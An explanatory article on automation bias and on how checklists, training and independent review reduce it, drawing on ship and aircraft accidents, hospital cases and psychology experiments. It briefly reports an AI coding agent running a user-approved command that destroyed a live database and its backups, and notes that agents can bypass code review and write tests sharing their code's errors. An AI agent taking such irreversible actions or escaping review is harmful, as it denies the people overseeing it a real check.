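# Automation Bias, Checklists and Independent Review in Aviation, Medicine, Engineering and AI-Assisted Programming

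## What are automation bias, checklists and independent review?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of finding and checking information oneself. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. It is now also a concern in hospitals and in programming, where AI systems write a growing share of the code. Checklists and independent review are older safeguards against error. A checklist is a short, fixed list of items that someone must confirm before work continues. An independent review is a check by a person or system that did not produce the work and does not start from the producer's conclusion.

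A shipping accident illustrates most of these ideas. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the GPS antenna cable, which worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver lost its satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from heading and speed alone. It marked the change with a one-second beep and very small letters on its screen. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current, so the ship drifted slowly west while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned track.

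Every hour the officer on watch read a position off the GPS receiver and plotted it on a paper chart. The chart room also held a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land instead of satellites. At the site of the grounding, it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB still concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The second officer, who had the last watch, regarded the Loran-C as a spare in case the GPS failed. He never found a channel buoy he was expecting, but told the captain that he had seen it. When lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

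The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with poor training by the cruise line, poor design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. So automation bias is one part of the explanation. Accidents are also a skewed sample, since nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer checked the other receiver and corrected the course.

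### The errors and their names

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available information that contradicts it. The Royal Majesty's officers made both types of error. They missed the GPS failure because no lasting alarm sounded, and they kept steering by the map after the lookouts' reports had contradicted it.

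Pilots can make an omission error by assuming that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide lift at low speed, and crashed shortly afterwards. The aircraft had a system to warn pilots of this mistake, but it failed. The NTSB later wrote that the crew had apparently relied on the system instead of checking the flaps themselves.

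A 2013 case at a San Francisco hospital is an example of a commission error. A prescription called for a 16-year-old to take 39 antibiotic pills at once, when the correct dose was one, according to UCSF (2015), the university that runs the hospital. The nurse thought the number looked high. According to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, saw that the head nurse was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed 39, which settled her doubt, although the system was only repeating the same order. She gave him the pills, and hours later he had a seizure.

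In programming, automation bias usually does little damage. An AI assistant might write a function that handles time zones wrongly, and the programmer accepts it even though the correct function is open in the next window. Sometimes the damage is larger, as in a case Fortune (2026) reported. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a new website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds or deletes whole server setups from a stored record of what exists. His new laptop lacked that record, and an old copy of it later ended up in the working folder. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, he then approved a command to destroy what he took to be leftovers. The command erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI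 agent".

Over-reliance means relying on an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is correct. Grigorev's story contains a likely example of under-reliance too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude had advised him against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as the old one, but he decided that a separate setup wasn't worth the trouble. If he had taken the advice, the mistake would probably have done much less damage.

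Some authors treat automation bias and over-reliance as the same thing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for instance, defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Separating the habit from its result is useful because a person can skip all checking and still come to no harm as long as the aid is right. Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely, usually while busy with other tasks. A research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and finds them in experts as well as novices.

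To measure automation bias and how well checklists and independent review work, researchers need a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker detects. A fair test also counts how much correct work the checker rejects, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error but makes the aid useless.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why a person whose only job is to check a machine might do it badly predates the term automation bias. It comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which comes down to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

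Taking over from an automatic process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching the process may handle it like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for its current state, which takes time to build; Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. And operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

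Monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some employers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, which is close to what happened in the Royal Majesty's chart room twelve years later.

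A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". It leads to the paper's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

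Bainbridge supported this argument with a handful of studies but did not measure how large the effects are. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including regular practice at manual control and automatic systems that fail obviously. The Royal Majesty's GPS, by contrast, failed with very little noticeable sign. Commentators have since applied the paper to AI agents that do office work under a person's supervision, as in *AI and the ironies of automation*. The paper applies only partly to programming. A person reviewing a proposed change to a program has no dial to watch and no plant to stabilise within seconds, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The points about fading skill and about judging a more capable machine apply much better.

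### Checklists

Pilots use checklists to confirm that they have set up the aircraft correctly for each phase of flight. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a NASA study that included observations of 42 airline crews at work, Degani and Wiener (1990) distinguish two ways of running a checklist.

With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the result before they move on to the next. With the challenge-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. Then one of them reads out each critical item, both check that it is set correctly, and the other pilot calls out the setting.

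Challenge-response covers each item twice, once during the set-up and again on the list, so a pilot who forgets the flaps has another chance to notice. With a do-list, an interruption can make the crew skip an item, and nothing later in the procedure will bring it up again. Both methods also have the two pilots check each other's work, which helps only if both of them actually look.

A checklist suits errors that someone could foresee and write down, such as the wrong depth alarm setting on the Royal Majesty. The alarm should have been set to 3 metres, but after the ship ran aground, investigators found it at 0, the harbour setting, which silenced it. At the usual setting, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. "Depth alarm set to 3 metres" would therefore be a good checklist item, while "Is the GPS wrong?" would be a poor one because an officer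 could honestly answer no just by looking at the GPS.

### What makes a review independent

A check can look independent without being so. The captain of the Royal Majesty required the officers to plot positions by hand, apparently to check the automatic system, but they took the positions from the GPS, and the NTSB concluded that the plotting "in no way verified" the system. The autopilot also had an alarm for when the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same heading and speed sensors, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

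Correlated errors are errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, so that the second adds less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose two reviewers check 100 faulty pieces of work, and each catches 60 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the first lets 40 through and the second lets through 40 per cent of those, which leaves 16. If they miss exactly the same faults, 40 remain and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, partly because some faults are hard for everybody to catch.

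The reviewer therefore needs separate information, and also needs to reach a judgement before hearing the producer's. The chief officer saw an object on the radar roughly when and where he expected a certain buoy, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, about 17 miles to the west. He told the investigators that the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary.

### How a code change reaches users

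Programmers use versions of all these safeguards, in a fairly standard order. The author of a change edits a private copy of the program and runs tests, which are small programs that execute the code and compare the result with the expected one. The author then opens a pull request, which asks for the change to be reviewed and added to the shared code, and a server runs the tests again. Some teams add a checklist to the pull request form, with items such as whether the author has written new tests. In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions and requests corrections before accepting it. The author then merges the approved change into the shared code, and a release system installs the new version on the live servers. Careful teams install it on a few servers first, so that they can withdraw it if something breaks.

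Even without AI, this review is only partly independent, because the reviewer usually starts from the author's description of what the change does.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps with little human input. People who write code themselves have to think about each line at least once, but people who instruct an agent may never read the code. The agent often writes the tests as well, so if it misunderstands the task, the code and the tests can contain the same error and agree with each other, as the ship's two position estimates did. An agent also produces changes faster than colleagues can read them.

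Finally, an agent with access to live systems can bypass the usual review process. The command that deleted Grigorev's database went through no pull request or second reader, and his own approval was the only check. It also deleted the automatic snapshots he had counted on for recovery. He got his data back because Amazon, which hosted it, had kept a hidden copy, and he now stores backups elsewhere.

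### Three claims to test

The case for bringing checklists and independent review to AI-written code rests on three claims.

1. People over-rely on automation. Stories of accidents can't establish this. The evidence has to show that people accept wrong outputs which they would have caught unaided, and how often they do so.
2. Checklists and independent review reduced error in other fields. A fall in accidents after a hospital or an airline adopts a checklist is weak support, because other things usually change in the same years. Comparisons with similar places that did not adopt one are worth more.
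3. The same safeguards will work for code that AI writes. This could be false even if the other claims are true. A cockpit checklist covers the same few critical settings on every flight, whereas each change to a program is new, and its worst fault may be one that nobody thought to put on a list. An independent reviewer, likewise, needs separate information and enough time to use it.

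## What did the first experiments on automation bias find?

To show that people accept mistakes they would have caught unaided, an experiment has to give the same task to two groups, one with an automated aid and one without. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such an experiment, using simulated cockpit tasks. Skitka's report to NASA describes the same experiment in more detail.

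### The flight task

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. After ten minutes of practice, each worked alone at a screen with four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. This task never paused and took the most attention. In the second, a square moved slowly across a map, and whenever it reached a red or blue triangle the student had to press the button of that colour, as if radioing in a position. The third held four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three gauges went red at once. After ten seconds the gauge returned to normal by itself, and the student could no longer respond.

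The fourth part was for the automated aid, which only half the students had. The aid displayed a message when something happened and recommended a response. The other students had to notice everything themselves.

Each student went through 100 events in eight runs of just over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that all the other instruments were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

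| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Routine events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events. Students with it missed about 41 per cent of them, although they had the same map and gauges. These omission errors are the experiment's best evidence, because both groups faced the same events.

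Commission errors were more frequent. Students followed 65 per cent of the wrong directives on average. Only one student followed none, and nearly half followed five or all six. There is no unaided figure for comparison, because people working without the aid receive no directives.

In the discussion section of the NASA report, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but the mean of 2.44 misses implies 59 per cent. The trade publication Aviation Today gave the error rate as 41 per cent, which fits the mean. The 65 per cent figure is probably a mistake, since it is also the share of wrong directives that students followed.

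### Was the aid worth having?

Students with the aid still did better overall, by about five events in 100. In their journal abstract, Skitka and colleagues lead with the finding that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but not of the totals in the NASA report.

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the routine events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly a fifth of events. This estimate is rough because people might well check more often if an aid failed that much.

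For the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, while on routine events only the right button counted. This probably explains part of why unaided students seemed almost perfect on the six events yet got 16 of the 88 routine ones wrong. The aid's gain on routine events came from helping students choose the right button as well as notice that something had happened.

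A student who did exactly what the aid recommended, and nothing when it recommended nothing, would have scored 88. The students averaged 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve mistakes, but got about five routine events wrong that the aid had right. Together, the students and the aid scored barely higher than the aid would have alone, which is a poor result if the person is meant to be a safeguard.

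On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events and gave the right directive about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so over-reliance in this experiment did not come from overrating the aid.

Within the group, students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. But they gave these estimates after the task, and students who kept checking the gauges would have seen more of the aid's mistakes. Their low opinion of the aid could be a result of checking as easily as a cause of it.

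### Pilots and the false fire warning

Students with ten minutes of practice may rely on an aid because they don't know the job. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, therefore tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

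During the preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system later showed a false engine fire message, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

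Many of the pilots also seem to have believed that they had applied it. Mosier recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) that pilots in this study and a later one "remembered" several other indicators confirming the fire, and used them to justify the shutdown, though those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, since experienced pilots see what they expect to see. The pilots may also have filled in the missing evidence later, when asked to explain themselves. Either way, a person's statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did, which is a problem for any safeguard whose only record is a tick or a spoken "checked".

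The researchers also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible might lead pilots to check the automation and avoid errors, or careful pilots might just be more likely to feel responsible and to check.

The engine-fire result is striking, but it comes from a single kind of event in a simulator, where shutting down a healthy engine endangers nobody. In a real aircraft, ignoring a true fire warning is very dangerous, which might make a quick shutdown look reasonable, though the pilots themselves said it was not.

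### Is it really automation that people follow?

In the flight task, the aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something different. A student who simply preferred action to inaction would have followed the wrong directives without any special trust in the computer. Skitka tested this possibility with three sets of written scenarios.

In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students read that each source was 50, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, then chose which engine to turn off. They followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01.

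In the other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, one source recommended stopping and the other indicated no problem. Again the students had no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source recommended action, particularly when action was safe or inaction was dangerous. A preference for action may therefore explain some of the 3.92 wrong directives followed in the flight task. It can't explain the omission errors, because missing an event means doing nothing.

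Skitka concluded that people in the flight task probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than comparing them with the aid and preferring the aid. The scenarios support this only indirectly. In them, people read two percentages side by side, which takes little effort, and had no joystick to attend to at the same time.

### Is following a mostly correct aid an error?

It is reasonable to rely a good deal on an aid that is right 94 per cent of the time, because checking takes attention from other work. On this view the students made a sensible choice, though it led to errors on a few events that the experimenters had planted.

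This defence works better for omission errors than for commission errors. Catching an unannounced event required a student to keep watching the map and all four gauges, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary, whereas checking a directive took only a glance at the place it referred to. Relying on the aid also had no visible benefit elsewhere. Students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick task, and they rated the experiment as just as difficult and their own effort as just as great. Their best policy was therefore to use the aid's messages as prompts and look at the gauge before pressing anything, which they could have done.

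The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Each student had only six chances to make each type of error, and only course credit was at stake. Skitka's second study, of one- and two-person crews, again found that students followed more than half of the wrong directives, so the result is not limited to one sample, but both studies came from the same laboratory and used the same software. The aid also failed on 12 events in about 67 minutes, far more often than would be acceptable in a real warning system. Real operators see fewer failures and may check even less as a result, in which case the experiments underestimate the problem.

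People don't always rely on automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment by Riley in which students could choose to hand part of a simple computer task to an automated system. Only 35 per cent did so under normal conditions, and 50 per cent when the workload was high. Some students were right to decline, since in one condition the system was correct only half the time. But students did not use the system less after it failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout its failure. Students in Skitka's task had no such choice, because the messages appeared whether they wanted them or not.

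### A larger test with AI suggestions

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table had a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 is a category of indirect emissions). The worker either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers had written the claims by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same material.

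Catch rates depended heavily on the type of mistake. Workers caught 82 per cent of simple copying errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke a rule for valid figures, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

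So people still accept wrong suggestions when the evidence against them is on the same screen. It is unclear how much of this is automation bias, because Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions. The experiment therefore can't repeat Skitka's most important comparison, between people with an aid and people without one. Some tables were also hard. In one, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. The workers who rejected it were under-relying on the AI.

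Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half the workers saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones, which made no meaningful difference to how they handled the other seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth also made no meaningful difference, though it was only 0.75 pounds. The third change required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, which supports Beck and colleagues' warning about extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for those who only had to click.

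The researchers also surveyed 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Similarly, Skitka's students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors. However, scepticism may not be an advantage with better systems. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. With an aid as reliable as the one in the flight task, routinely rejecting its suggestions would have lowered their scores.

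## Why do people over-rely on automated advice, and what reduces it?

The students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives, so overtrust alone can't explain their errors. Researchers have suggested that people may also be busy with something else or find checking too much work. They may think the machine judges better than they do, or feel that noticing problems is no longer their job when a machine is present.

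### Divided attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute over-reliance mainly to competition between tasks. Operators who have to do manual work while monitoring an automated system put the manual work first, because the system seems to be working well without them. According to their review, simple practice does not fix this.

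Some of the earliest evidence came from Parasuraman's laboratory. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

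After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So complacency required both a second task and an aid that behaved consistently. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, which suggests that an unchanging aid makes people complacent even when it isn't a good one. A routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes may remind people to check it. Employers can stage failures during training without making the system itself less reliable.

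### The cost of checking

Divided attention can't be the whole explanation for over-reliance. An earlier review, cited by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also found automation bias when people had only one task, and linked it to how hard it was to verify that the automation was right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain over-reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, while working on the problem takes a lot. Accepting is therefore the more attractive choice when checking is hard and a mistake would have only minor consequences.

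The experiment tested this idea with mazes that each had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone did about as well, at 83.5 per cent in a pilot test, so participants had little reason to prefer the AI's judgement to their own. They accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10), and most often on the hardest (50 by 50). They had no other tasks to distract them, such as working a joystick or watching a fuel gauge, so the difficulty of the maze was enough to increase over-reliance.

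### Deference and shared responsibility

Bainbridge argued that nobody can properly check a machine that knows more than they do, which suggests that deference is another cause. Skitka found some support for this in a questionnaire after the flight task. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. For the belief that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.66. But the students gave these answers, like their reliability estimates, after the task, so the beliefs may be a result of checking less and not a cause of it.

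*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a stronger sign of deference, from an experiment that recorded what people looked at. Engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent followed it. Most of them had not looked up all the readings needed to test it, but about a fifth, three or four people, had looked up every reading that proved the aid wrong and still ordered the wrong repair. They may have trusted the aid over the evidence or failed to understand what they saw. Either way, requiring them to check the readings would not have helped.

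People who share responsibility for a task can also put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If the same happens with automated aids, adding a second checker could make both checkers less careful.

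### How many errors slip through

All these causes lower the catch rate, and the catch rate determines how many errors do damage:

errors that slip through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that three aids each produce 1,000 outputs. The figures are illustrative.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
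| 2% | 20 | 30% | 14 |

A more accurate aid is safer only if it improves faster than its users' checking declines, so an aid that makes half as many errors as another can still leave more of them uncaught. To match the 20 errors that get past users of the worst aid, users of the 5 per cent aid would have to catch 60 per cent of its errors. Users of the 2 per cent aid would not have to check anything, since it makes only 20 errors in total.

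The number of outputs matters just as much. If the 2 per cent aid is so convenient that people use it for 2,000 outputs, 28 errors go uncaught, more than with the worst aid at 1,000. The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful and omits the correct outputs that a suspicious checker rejects. As an aid improves, the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice, which would lower the catch rate even if people checked as carefully as before.

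### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Skitka's second study used the same flight software and the same kind of aid to test three obvious ways of raising the catch rate. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Over four runs, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

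The crews also received different training. Skitka told a third of them that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another third that they must. The remaining crews also had to check every directive, and they learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids (automation bias), what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

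| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Crews could check | 3.84 |
| Crews must check | 3.31 |
| Crews learned about the bias | 2.59 |

Teaching crews about the bias cut commission errors by about a third. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person had any effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The journal version, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

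This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two are consistent if "prevented" means eliminated. Crews who had learned about the bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, compared with 64 per cent for crews who were free to check or not, so training can reduce the bias without eliminating it.

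The evidence for the training effect is weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest, though. Her report gives an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, of 12.80. Her averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews for each kind of training, give about 3.8. The larger number is probably an intermediate figure from the same calculation. With the lower value, the drop from 3.84 to 2.59 is still statistically significant, but the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 is not. So the lecture on automation bias may have worked no better than a firm instruction to check.

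The lack of any benefit from a second person is more convincing. The crews missed about three in ten of the unannounced events. If both members of a pair had watched as carefully as someone working alone, and missed events independently, the pair would have missed only about one in ten. An experiment of this size would very likely have detected that difference, although it could easily have missed a small one. This was far from an independent review, because the two students shared a screen, saw the same messages at the same moment, and both had other work to do.

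Skitka mentions a parallel study with professional pilots at NASA's Ames centre, in which automation bias also persisted. The study included only two-person crews, so it can't show whether two pilots do better than one.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Experiencing an aid's failures may reduce over-reliance more than warnings do, and the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues was designed to test this. All 24 students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session, then learned to use the aid on another day. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during this training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

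Then everyone worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It dealt correctly with nine faults before missing the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with a failing aid. The practised group had also looked up more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute against 14.

The groups were very small, and the percentages correspond to about eight of ten students against two of 11. Even so, this is one of the largest effects in this research, and it was on omission errors, which none of Skitka's measures had reduced. At the next missed fault the difference had almost disappeared, because the students who had only received a warning had now seen the aid fail, and 22 per cent of them missed it. They learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training.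 A staged failure is useful because the first real one may cause serious harm.

Practice with missed faults made no difference to how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, and both groups were about equally likely to follow the false one at the end. Students who spotted the false diagnosis had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave false diagnoses during training, and students went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't keep a closer watch when it was silent. Training of this kind would therefore need to include each way an aid can fail, and someone would have to know those ways beforehand.

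### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to add a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. For instance, they may have to commit to an answer before they see the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation and counts checklists among the original examples.

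Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The ordinary designs immediately showed its suggestion and an explanation. The forcing designs made participants decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

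| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient, when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, and the three versions did not differ significantly. But people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing made almost no difference to the overall success rate, so its gains on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong must have been offset by losses on the rest. A rough calculation from the averages gives success rates on those remaining questions of about 72 per cent with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with forcing. Some participants probably stuck with their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Whether forcing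 is worthwhile depends on how much more harm comes from accepting a wrong suggestion than from rejecting a right one. In medicine, it may well be worthwhile.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants who scored low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. This is a problem for the whole approach, because people can wait out a forced pause without using it to think.

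Over-reliance also depends on whether accepting or rejecting advice takes more work. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. Buçinca's versions put the effort before the suggestion, so agreeing with the AI was not much easier than disagreeing. A form that requires a written reason for overriding the AI, but not for accepting its advice, would probably increase over-reliance.

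### Explanations

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that whether an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much work they save people in checking its answers. In maze-solving tasks, highlighting the AI's suggested path on the maze reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes, but not on the easy and medium ones. Easy mazes took little effort to solve even without an explanation. Giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, because the list took too much effort to follow.

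The researchers then made the mistakes as obvious as they could. A wrong suggestion always came with a path that ran through a wall of the maze, and in one version the path turned blue from the wall onwards. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the effort-based account, since anyone could see the mistake at a glance.

These explanations accurately showed how the AI had reached its answer, so a wrong answer always came with visible evidence against it. Real explanations often lack this advantage. A fluent justification for a wrong answer may contain nothing as obviously wrong as a path through a wall. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple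 explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review covers only part of the evidence because it left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject. Romeo and Conti recommend designing explanations that help people verify the answer themselves, which is close to what the maze experiments imply.

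### Accountability and higher stakes

If people weigh effort against benefit, paying more for correct answers should reduce over-reliance. In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve mazes at two pay rates, one cent and 50 cents per correct answer. Participants over-relied less at the higher rate. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment may have failed because only the most accurate tenth of workers could win it. People who doubted they would win had little reason to check one more table, whereas 50 cents for the next maze is an immediate reward.

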